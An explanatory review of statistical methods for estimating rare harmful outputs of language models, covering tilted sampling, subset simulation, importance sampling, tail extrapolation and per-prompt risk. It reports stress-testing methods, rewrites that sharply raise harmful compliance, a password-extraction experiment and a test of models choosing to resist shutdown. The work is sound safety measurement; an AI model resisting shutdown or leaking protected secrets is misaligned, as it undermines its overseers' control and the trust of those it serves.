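A negative λ favours answers with high values of φ, and a positive λ favours low ones. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same form as the ideal solution for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the observable in place of the reward. A tester could therefore use it to make a model worse through a process much like the training developers use to improve one.

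The tester can't sample from the tilted distribution directly, because calculating Z(λ) exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Transition path sampling gets around this by editing one answer repeatedly:

1. Generate an answer with the original model.
2. Pick a random point in the answer, keep the text before it and have the model write the rest again.
3. Calculate the observable for the old and new versions.
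4. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))), or else keep the old one.
5. Repeat from the second step.

With λ = −1, the tester always accepts an edit that raises the observable, and accepts one that lowers it by 2 about 14% of the time. Over many steps, the chain visits each answer in proportion to its probability under the tilted distribution. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the tester needs only the text the model generates. A commercial service could in principle provide this if it let users supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

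The researchers recovered the original probabilities by giving each answer the weight Z(λ) × exp(λφ(y)). They estimated the unknown constants Z(λ) by running chains with several values of λ. Neighbouring values produce overlapping sets of answers, and the overlaps determine how the constants relate to one another. They also added 200,000 answers drawn directly from the original model.

Their experiment used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. It continued a sentence about a rhinoceros in a forest for 100 tokens, and the main observable was a standard index of reading difficulty:

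4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. A very high score is a harmless failure for this model. Another observable was the logarithm of an answer's probability.

For each observable, both direct sampling and the tilted method generated roughly 400 million tokens. The 4.2 million direct answers included few or no cases at the extremes. The tilted chains covered these ranges and measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. Their confidence intervals at the extremes were also much narrower.

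These estimates were still rough. When the researchers compared the full results with those from the first half of each run, some values at the extremes had changed by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that these values are probably of the right order of magnitude. For one of four other prompts they tried, the method also reached no further than direct sampling at one end of the range.

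Transition path sampling produces examples as well as probabilities. Many of the hardest texts to read were unsophisticated. In one, a character's name broke down into the syllable "ru", repeated dozens of times. The model gave many of these texts a fairly high probability, although nothing like them appeared in its training data. The researchers suggest that a filter could save compute by checking for repeated tokens instead of calculating the reading score of each finished text.

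Under a strong tilt, a chain that reached one of these very repetitive answers tended to get stuck there, because almost every edit made the score less extreme. Edits also rarely change the opening, because the model rewrites only what follows a chosen point in the answer. In a 100-token answer, about 1% of edits change the first token.

To apply the method to offensive language, a tester would need an observable that lets the distribution shift gradually. A label of offensive or inoffensive does not, because it is either 0 or 1. Dorman and colleagues suggest a smoother substitute, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text. A toxicity score from 0 to 1 would suit insults, but it would work poorly for a politely worded stereotype, which might score no higher than any other polite answer.

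### Reaching a rare event in steps of 10%

Subset simulation breaks one small probability into several larger ones. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in 2001 for engineering problems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models under the name RareTrap.

The tester first runs 1,000 random prompts and scores each answer for severity. The 100 prompts with the most severe answers pass the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100, keeping a change only if the new answer also passes the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The top 10% of the new set define a higher threshold, and the process repeats. If F₁ to F₆ are the events of passing successive thresholds, then

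P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅) = 0.1⁶ = 1/1,000,000

Each step after the first keeps 100 prompts and adds 900, so six steps take 5,500 answers. If the prompts within each step were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million answers to match that. The real error would be larger, because many of the prompts are slightly changed copies of one another.

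This calculation assumes that severe answers lie close to moderately severe ones, so that small changes to a prompt can lead from a curt reply to an insult. There are no intermediate steps to follow if the model is perfectly polite until one exact phrase triggers an insult.

RareTrap uses only the model's answers. To create prompts that it can change gradually, it starts with 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using a small open model's representation of its vocabulary. A slight change in the numbers changes some of the tokens. The prompts come from a precisely defined distribution, but a person would be unlikely to type them.

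Eshra and colleagues measured two failures that waste computing power, answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. They tested ten open models for both failures, with two sets of prompts each, and the method reached the target in all 40 cases. In 16 cases, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough. The paper's claim to measure probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations refers to these 16 cases, in which the method is ordinary direct sampling.

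The researchers also tested two commercial models for long answers. They estimated that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, would exceed 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of these prompts. In nearly all the answers that reached the limit, private reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user received no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they estimated a rate of about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 answers. Sampling that many answers directly would have found about one case.

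The open models always gave their most probable answer, so only the prompt varied by chance. The commercial models sampled their answers at random, so their figures reflect chance in both the prompt and the answer.

No run went beyond four steps, and none of the estimated probabilities was lower than about one in 4,300, so reaching one in a million in six steps has been calculated but not demonstrated. In four cases, the researchers compared five runs of RareTrap with direct sampling, and the average estimates fell within direct sampling's 95% intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

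The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 generated more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of those built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how often these failures occur in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. On the Qwen3-0.6B set, the open models' rates of runaway answers ranged from 0.13% for one newer Nemotron model to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

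Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used prompts that read more naturally in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, whose title refers to 99.999% accuracy. They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems with blanks, then filled them in to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. A model's mistakes were very unevenly spread across these versions. On one problem about a juggler, 82% of the open model gpt-oss-20b's mistakes came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

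The cross-entropy method uses this pattern to find mistakes faster. It starts by filling the blanks at random and recording which values lead to mistakes. It then makes those values more likely, runs another batch and repeats. Importance sampling with the resulting distribution estimates the error rate over all versions of the problem. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many answers as this method for the same precision.

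The method cannot start until a batch contains a failure, because a batch with no mistakes leaves the distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few mistakes for a reliable estimate. The error rates they reported were mostly between about one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well short of five nines (one error in 100,000).

This approach would suit a failure like the one in Google's AI Overviews, where the risk depended heavily on the nationality in an otherwise fixed sentence. A tester could leave blanks for the person's nationality and sex, and the method would soon concentrate on the combinations that produced warnings. But the tester would first have to think of testing sentences about being alone with a stranger.

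### How an estimate can go wrong

Importance sampling can miss part of the risk even when the calculated error is small. Suppose again that a model answers some prompt offensively once in 10,000 draws, but that half of these answers are crude insults and half are polite stereotypes. An altered model gives insults in 20% of its draws and stereotypes in only one in 100,000. A set of 500 draws from the altered model will contain no stereotypes 99.5% of the time. The estimate will then be about one in 20,000, half the true risk, and if the insults have similar weights, the calculated error will be small.

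In the remaining 0.5% of tests, a stereotype appears with a weight of about 5. This adds 5/500, or 1%, to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but a tester who runs the test once will most likely report half the true risk.

Mixing in the original model makes the stereotypes possible, but not common enough to appear in 500 draws. A better check is to repeat the estimate with a second model altered in a different way, for example towards prejudice instead of abuse. If the two estimates differ by more than their calculated errors, at least one of them is missing some kind of answer. Agreement is less informative, since both alterations could miss the same kind.

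Any method that has to find examples may miss some failures entirely. Wu and Hilton give the case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a code designed so that nobody can recover the prompt from it. Finding a prompt that produces a given code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, although the true probability is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random numbers. Ordinary offensive language is much easier to find, but a failure that depends on a secret phrase could be similarly hard to find.

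Detector errors can also distort the estimate, because false alarms usually carry large weights. In the original example, the altered model gives harmless answers in 80% of its draws, compared with 99.99% for the unaltered model, so a harmless answer has an average weight of about 1.25. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless answer among 500, it adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. The tester can guard against this by rereading the flagged answers with the largest weights, which takes an afternoon in a small test.

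The prompts are a larger obstacle to measuring prevalence. The table compares the studies by what they measured, what they varied and what access they needed.

| Study | Behaviour | What varied | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One particular next token | Random strings of tokens | Parameters |
| Angell and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests, sycophancy, hallucination | Draws for a fixed prompt | Parameters |
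| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with harmful requests | Draws for a fixed prompt | Parameters |
| Dorman and colleagues | Reading difficulty, probability of the text | Draws for a fixed prompt | Text only |
| Eshra and colleagues | Runaway length, repetition | Artificial prompts | Text only |
| Kim and colleagues | Mistakes in school maths | Blanks in fixed problems, and draws | Text only |

Angell and colleagues came closest to measuring offensive language. One of their requests was about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and a model that helps with it may well write something offensive. But the judge scored how much an answer helped the user, so an answer that insulted the user without helping would have counted as safe.

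Methods that vary only the sampled output estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. They work well for a model that carries a tiny risk on every prompt, but they are little use for a model that is dangerous on one prompt in 500,000, because the tester would first have to find that prompt. The studies that varied the prompts could find such prompts, but only within distributions the researchers had made up.

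A developer with traffic logs could apply importance sampling to real prompts. OpenAI has suggested a version of this, replaying risky conversations more often than they occur. If a classifier marks 1% of conversations as hostile and the developer draws half of all replays from them, each hostile conversation gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others gets 1.98. If the prevalence of offensive outputs is one in a million and 90% of them occur in hostile conversations, a million replays will contain about 45 offensive outputs instead of one.

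The 500,000 replays of ordinary conversations would contain none of the other 10% of offensive outputs about 95% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 0.9 per million. That is close enough for estimating overall prevalence, but a developer would learn very little about how often the model insults people who have done nothing to provoke it.

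## Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

A tester who gets no offensive outputs from 1,000 prompts has learned only that the rate of such outputs is probably below 0.3%. But the prompts probably differed in risk. One may have had a one in 100,000 chance of producing an offensive output, and another a one in a billion chance. If the riskiest prompt among 1,000 is ten times as risky as the riskiest among 100, the riskiest among 100,000 is likely to be riskier still, and the tester can estimate by how much from this trend.

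The case for extrapolation is that developers can use the worst prompts in a small test to measure how the worst case grows with volume, and so forecast a failure before it first occurs. Counting and adversarial search can detect a failure only after the model has produced it.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample and how they grow with sample size. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from perhaps 50 years of records. Just as the averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution, their maximums, if they settle into any stable pattern, follow one of three families of distribution. The Gumbel family covers tails that thin out quickly, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, where a new record may be many times the old one. The reverse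 Weibull family covers quantities with an upper limit. A forecaster who knows the family can extrapolate from a few of the highest values, but choosing the wrong family produces errors that grow the further the forecast extends.

### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues assumed that per-prompt risks follow the Gumbel pattern once they are on a suitable scale. If p is the risk of a prompt, its score is

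ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score spreads risks, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a risk of 1% has −1.53 and a risk of 99% has 4.60. Every score corresponds to a risk below 1, so no extrapolation can produce an impossible probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line:

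log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Estimate the risk of every prompt in the test and convert it to a score.
2. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score gets a share of 1/1,000, the next 2/1,000, and so on.
3. Fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Set the share to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
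5. Convert the score back into a risk: p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose the worst risk is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Prompts | Exponent | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
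| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 2.89 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 million | 2.41 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the worst risk among the 1,000 prompts had been 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be four times as high. Fitting ten scores makes the forecast less dependent on any single prompt, but ten is still few, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

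They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with model training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Taking the worst of more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar rule. The analogy is suggestive but isn't a derivation, and the case for the straight line depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

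### Three quantities to forecast

The worst-prompt risk is the highest per-prompt risk among n prompts, and the fitted line gives its likely value directly.

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds some threshold, such as 1% or 50%. To forecast it, the tester uses the line to find the number of prompts, n, at which the worst risk reaches the threshold. In the example, the worst risk reaches 1% at about 106 million prompts, so roughly one prompt in 106 million would exceed a 1% risk.

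The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer. Nobody has measured the risks of the n future prompts, so Jones and colleagues simulate them. They draw most from the values in the test and the rarest from the extended line.

Aggregate risk is useful when a single harmful output could be catastrophic, but less useful for offensive language on a large service. A model that produces one offensive output per million will almost certainly produce at least one in 30 million outputs, and a model with a tenth of that rate will do so about 95% of the time. To tell these models apart, a developer needs the expected number of offensive outputs, which is the sum of the risks. The same simulation could produce this number, although the paper does not report it.

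### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments measured whether models would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and none of the experiments concerned offensive language. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them.

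Measuring 100,000 tiny risks per substance by repeated sampling would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would answer with one specific sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Neither probability captures the full risk, because a model can give the same information in many different sentences.

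The paper compares the straight line with a log-normal fit, which treats all the test scores as normally distributed and extrapolates from their average and spread. The table converts the paper's average errors from powers of ten into factors.

| Forecast | Prompts in the test | Prompts forecast | Error of the straight line | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47 times | 235 times |
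| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Full set of 100,000 | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 times | 330 times |

The forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure Jones and colleagues chose for Anthropic's summary of the work. But the average error across all the forecasts was a factor of 47, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

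Before a release, an underestimate of risk is usually worse than an overestimate, because it gives the developer false confidence. The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-prompt risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Most prompts in a test are safe, so a method that fits all of them depends mostly on the prompts that matter least for estimating this risk.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to ordinary use. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5, while assuming that the highest risk in the test would not rise was off by a factor of about 3. This is good evidence that the method works on sampled answers, but only for fairly high risks, because a few hundred samples will usually contain no such answer when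 the risk is one in 10,000.

The experiment on misaligned choices used 100,000 sets of standing instructions for chatbots in fields such as sales and medicine as prompts. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions, for example whether it would resist being shut down. The straight-line forecast of the worst-prompt risk was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the test has pushed the risk above 50%, and in those cases the gap was smaller, with average errors of 14 points for the straight line and 18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged the risk over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

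Extrapolation was easier in all these tests than it would be with real traffic because their prompts were more uniform. The prompts about a given substance were variations on one instruction to one model, and the chatbot instructions came from a single template with different fields and tones filled in. A chatbot's users send a mixture of homework, computer code, romantic fiction and abuse.

### Predicting unseen prompts without a line

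Angell and colleagues made a related prediction without assuming any family of distributions. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the prompts in a test have a risk above τ, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation requires only the measured share and the assumption that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

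They tested it on 7,725 prompts, made by having Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. They used a random 30% as the test and the other 70% as the unseen prompts. They estimated each prompt's risk with importance sampling, which let them measure the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly relied on the probability of one chosen sentence. The predictions closely matched the results across a range of thresholds.

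The result is reassuring about the risk estimates, but it is an easy test of extrapolation. With 25 versions of each request and a random split, almost every request had versions on both sides, so the unseen prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. The unseen set was also only a little over twice the size of the test. Measured shares also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in the test, because above that level F(τ) equals 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero for any n. Forecasting a risk that nobody has observed requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which the straight line supplies. Angell and colleagues suggest using their risk estimates as the input to the line.

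### Why the line usually overshoots

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the straight-line method tends to forecast too high a risk even when the tail is perfectly straight. One reason is that the highest scores in a sample lie, on average, above the positions the method assigns to them, and the very highest score lies furthest above. The forecast risk therefore rises too quickly as the number of prompts grows.

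The table gives the average forecast error for a perfectly straight tail when the forecaster fits the ten highest scores. One unit of error is the rise in score from multiplying the number of prompts by e, about 2.7. An error of +1 therefore means that the forecast would have been right for 2.7 times as many prompts.

| Prompts in use, as a multiple of the test | Average error | Multiple for which the forecast would be right |
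|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.79 | 22 |
| 100 | +1.53 | 460 |
| 1,000 | +2.26 | 9,600 |

In the worked example, an error of +1.53 at 100,000 prompts would turn a true worst risk of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ into a forecast of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. A developer can tolerate an error of that size, and overestimating the risk is the cautious direction. The error also fits the earlier results of Jones and colleagues, who overestimated the worst-prompt risk in about two-thirds of cases, and by more the further they extrapolated.

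Real tails also curve away from the straight line used in the forecast. If risky prompts become scarce faster than the line assumes, the forecast overestimates by even more. If they become scarce more slowly, the overestimate shrinks, and a strong enough curve turns it into an underestimate.

### When the test misses a risky group

In Anthropic's summary, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down. The comparison also shows how such a prediction can fail, though they may not have intended it to. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and someone who measured only the warm water above it would predict the deeper temperatures badly.

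The equivalent for a language model is a small group of prompts that is much riskier than the rest. Suppose the group makes up a share ε of all prompts, the test contains m prompts and the deployed model receives N. Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that the group is absent from the test but present in use as

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] ≈ exp(−mε) × (1 − exp(−Nε))

If the group makes up one prompt in 20,000, a test of 1,000 prompts misses it 95% of the time, while 100,000 prompts in deployment include it more than 99% of the time. When the test misses the group, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them describes how risk grows only among such prompts. The line can then predict far too low a risk even if it fits the ten scores perfectly.

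To demonstrate this, Schwarzer and Niekum gave the small open model Qwen3-0.6B a password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately devious attempts to extract the password, and a few were computer-optimised attacks. In the paper's simplified illustration of this experiment, the line predicted that the worst prompt would extract the password with a probability of about 35%, but the true probability was about 93%.

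Google's AI Overviews had such a group in searches about being alone with a person of a named nationality. An even rarer group, making up one prompt in 500,000 and carrying a 50% risk of an offensive output, could account for an entire prevalence of one in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost always miss this group, and no one could infer its existence from the scores of the other prompts.

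A larger test improves the forecast only if it contains enough dangerous prompts for the fitted line to describe them properly, which takes many more than ten. If one in 500,000 prompts is dangerous, the test needs well over 5 million prompts. If a test happens to include only one or two dangerous prompts, they tilt the line sharply, and another test of the same size may give a very different forecast.

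### The shape of the tails in WildChat

In an appendix, Schwarzer and Niekum examined whether real conversations have straight tails, using WildChat, the public collection of conversations that OpenAI also used for its replays. They kept the roughly 602,000 conversations that open with a message in English and scored each one in several ways.

Two of the scores relate to offensive language. One came from Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The other was the probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its answer with one of 38 words or word fragments from a list of obscenities. It was calculated for about 121,000 conversations in which a filter had flagged the opening message or the record was marked as toxic. The remaining scores were the length of the assistant's answer and how unpredictable that answer was to Qwen3-0.6B, per token and in total.

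For each score, they repeatedly drew 5,000 conversations as a test, fitted the line to the ten highest values and used it to forecast the maximum among 50,000 others. A perfectly straight tail would give an average error of +0.79 at this scale. The table gives the actual average errors in the same units. The same conversation could be drawn more than once in the main analysis but not in the check.

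| Score | Average error | Average error in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Detoxify) | +2.46 | +1.60 |
| Length of the answer | +1.85 | +0.96 |
| Unpredictability per token | +0.83 | +1.13 |
| Probability of an obscene first word | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Total unpredictability | −0.66 | Not reported |

The toxicity forecast was much too high. An error of +2.46 means the line predicted the maximum expected from about 585,000 conversations, when there were only 50,000. For total unpredictability, the forecasts were too low on average, although some were far too high and others far too low. The same method can therefore forecast too high or too low on the same conversations, depending on what the tester measures.

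Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the high forecasts to a ceiling. If toxicity scores bunch together near an upper limit, the ten highest of 5,000 may still lie below the point where the tail bends, and a line through them continues past the limit. To check this, they ran the same forecast on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and found a large error of the same kind. Enlarging the test from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations, while still forecasting for ten times as many, did not reduce the toxicity error to that of a straight tail. A ceiling would produce this result because the forecast extends further as the test grows.

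The explanation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers tried to estimate how much of each error came from a gentle bend in the tail, but the result changed greatly with the settings they used. The paper's text describes the changes from the check as at most about 25%, but the error for length fell by almost half.

Fitting more than ten scores does not correct every forecast either. With 500 scores, the forecast for length went from too high to too low, while the error for unpredictability per token rose from +1.13 to +6.65. A developer would have to choose the number of scores separately for each behaviour, and could check that choice only against a larger test.

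The toxicity result is the closest that research on extrapolation has come to offensive language, but it does not concern per-prompt risk. Detoxify rates how toxic a text is, so a forecast of the maximum score predicts how toxic the worst text will be, not how likely any prompt is to produce it. The paper also does not specify whether Detoxify scored the users' messages or the assistant's answers.

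The probability that a model's first word is obscene is a true per-prompt risk, and the method's average error in estimating it was close to zero, which is encouraging. But large errors in both directions can average out to near zero. The measure also misses very offensive responses that don't open with an obscenity, such as polite stereotypes.

The scores also showed no sign of a risky group of prompts that the tests kept missing. Missing such a group would have lowered the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum do not rule out such groups. With tests of 5,000 prompts and forecasts for 50,000, their analysis could hardly have detected a group that makes up one prompt in 500,000.

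### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training the model further so that the line fits it better. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the deployment's risks, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

Training a model only to make its risk easier to forecast can increase the risk itself. In the illustrative password experiment, the forecast and actual risks were both about 98% on the trained model's worst prompt, so the model had become predictable partly by leaking the password more readily. The researchers therefore added a rule that blocks any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt. With this rule, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 for passwords not used in training, and the worst leak probabilities became negligible. On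 a larger model with 8 billion parameters, where the original forecast was already better, the forecast improved by a factor of only about 1.4, based on three runs.

The remedy requires examples of the risky group. The held-out passwords were new to the model, but it had trained on the same types of attack against other passwords. A developer who already knows that searches about strangers of a given nationality are dangerous could use this method, but would more likely fix the answers.

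### From thousands of prompts to tens of millions

Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They argue that reaching billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, but each further tenfold increase also brings in kinds of prompt that are ten times as rare. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to 30 million, a factor of 30,000, assumes that no group of prompts making up less than about 0.3% of traffic is much riskier than the prompts in the test. A group making up only 0.01% of traffic would supply 3,000 of the 30 million prompts.

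The forecast also assumes that the tail stays straight far beyond the ten scores that define it. In the worked example, the predicted worst risk at 10 million prompts is 390 times the highest risk measured. Jones and colleagues give no margins of error for their forecasts and list them as a future improvement. The forecast also assumes that prompts keep coming from the same distribution, but users' habits change over time.

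Finally, measuring the per-prompt risks of offensive language takes a lot of computation. Calculating the probability of one chosen sentence takes little, but a model can insult a person in countless ways. Estimating a risk of one in 100,000 to within 20% by direct sampling takes about 2.5 million answers to a single prompt, a tenth of what it takes to measure a prevalence of one in a million across all traffic. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. At 500 answers per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts needs 500,000. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number further by abandoning prompts that seem unlikely to reach the top ten after early samples.

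The saving shrinks if the developer enlarges the test to catch rarer groups. At 500 answers each, 50,000 prompts would need 25 million answers, as many as the direct measurement requires. If only one prompt in 500,000 were dangerous, that test would still miss the danger about 90% of the time. Sampling one answer to each of 25 million different prompts from real traffic would turn up about 50 dangerous prompts and 25 offensive outputs.

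## Whether the risk lies in rare prompts or in rare draws

When a chatbot insults someone who asked for help with homework, the prompt may have been an unusual one with a good chance of producing an insult each time it is sent, or it may have been an ordinary one for which the model happened to sample a rare insulting response.

If offensive outputs come from dangerous prompts, testers need more varied prompts, and a developer can fix the model's behavior on the kinds of prompts that cause them. If they come from unlucky draws, where a prompt that usually gets an acceptable answer occasionally gets an offensive one, testers need many answers to each prompt. Angell and colleagues object that most safety tests assume the first explanation. Such tests classify each prompt as dangerous or safe, often after sampling only one answer.

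One number describes where a model lies between these extremes. Suppose a model has just given an offensive answer and the developer sends the same prompt again. If q(x) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt x and r(x) is its per-prompt risk, the chance that the second answer is also offensive is

repeat rate = Σₓ q(x) r(x)² / Σₓ q(x) r(x)

The repeat rate is the chance that a prompt that has produced an offensive output will produce another when run again. If a model has a one-in-a-million risk on every prompt, its repeat rate is one in a million. A model with the same prevalence has a repeat rate of 50% if it fails half the time on one prompt in 500,000 and never on the rest. If half of a third model's offensive outputs came from each kind of prompt, its repeat rate would be about 25%, although no single prompt would have a 25% risk.

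For measuring prevalence alone, the dispute matters less than it seems. If a tester draws k answers to each of m random prompts, the variance of the estimated prevalence is

V/m + W/(mk)

where V is the variance of the risk between prompts and W is the average of r(1 − r), the variance between draws. For a fixed total of mk answers, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when every answer has its own prompt. If all prompts carry the same risk, V is zero and the choice makes no difference. Testers need repeated draws to learn the risk of particular prompts, which is what repairs and forecasts depend on.

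### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The best evidence for rare draws comes from Angell and colleagues. To check their importance sampling, they directly sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful requests. They also generated one greedy answer to each request. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
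|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers. But the share also rose steadily as the researchers drew more answers at the same temperature, so the number of answers must explain much of the difference. For most of these models, a request that looks safe in one attempt may carry a small risk that shows up only when the request is repeated.

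The table is weaker evidence about where most harmful answers come from, because many prompts can carry some risk while a few account for nearly all the failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to about five requests and at least one harmful sampled answer to about 230. If those five each had a 50% risk at temperature 1.0, the other 225 or so each had a risk of one in 1,000, and all requests arrived equally often, the five would account for over 90% of the harmful answers.

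These requests also asked for harmful output, which made it more likely on every draw. A request for a pancake recipe doesn't ask for an insult, so the risk of one could be many orders of magnitude lower.

### The same request in other words

The same study contains strong evidence that the risk lies in rare prompts. Grok-3 rewrote each request 25 times. The rewrites were not attempts to defeat the models' safety training, but some were far riskier than the original. Angell and colleagues give examples from two requests related to offensive language, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobia.

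| Request | Model | Risk of the original | Risk of the riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | Estimated as zero | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The smallest of these changes is a factor of about 2,000. A tester who drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to the original wording of the xenophobia request would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while a tester who drew one answer to each of the 25 rewrites would have at least a 28% chance.

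Picking the riskiest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of wording, because some estimates will be too high by luck. To guard against this, the researchers drew 100 answers directly from each model for both the original and the highest-estimate version of 100 requests. From the original to the highest-estimate version, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, but the exact ratios in the table are uncertain, especially where the original risk is too small to check.

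Risk this sensitive to wording complicates both sides of the dispute. A tester can't treat one wording as representative of a topic, however many answers they draw. A developer who repairs one dangerous wording may leave similar ones untouched, so a region of use can be harder to repair than it sounds.

### Repeated draws on more innocent prompts

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* studies something closer to ordinary offensive language. It took the first 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, some neutral and some known to provoke toxicity, and drew 100 continuations of each from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Most of the prompts produced no toxic continuation in any of those draws. The paper links to versions of both models from before post-training, so its rates are a poor guide to how a finished chatbot behaves.

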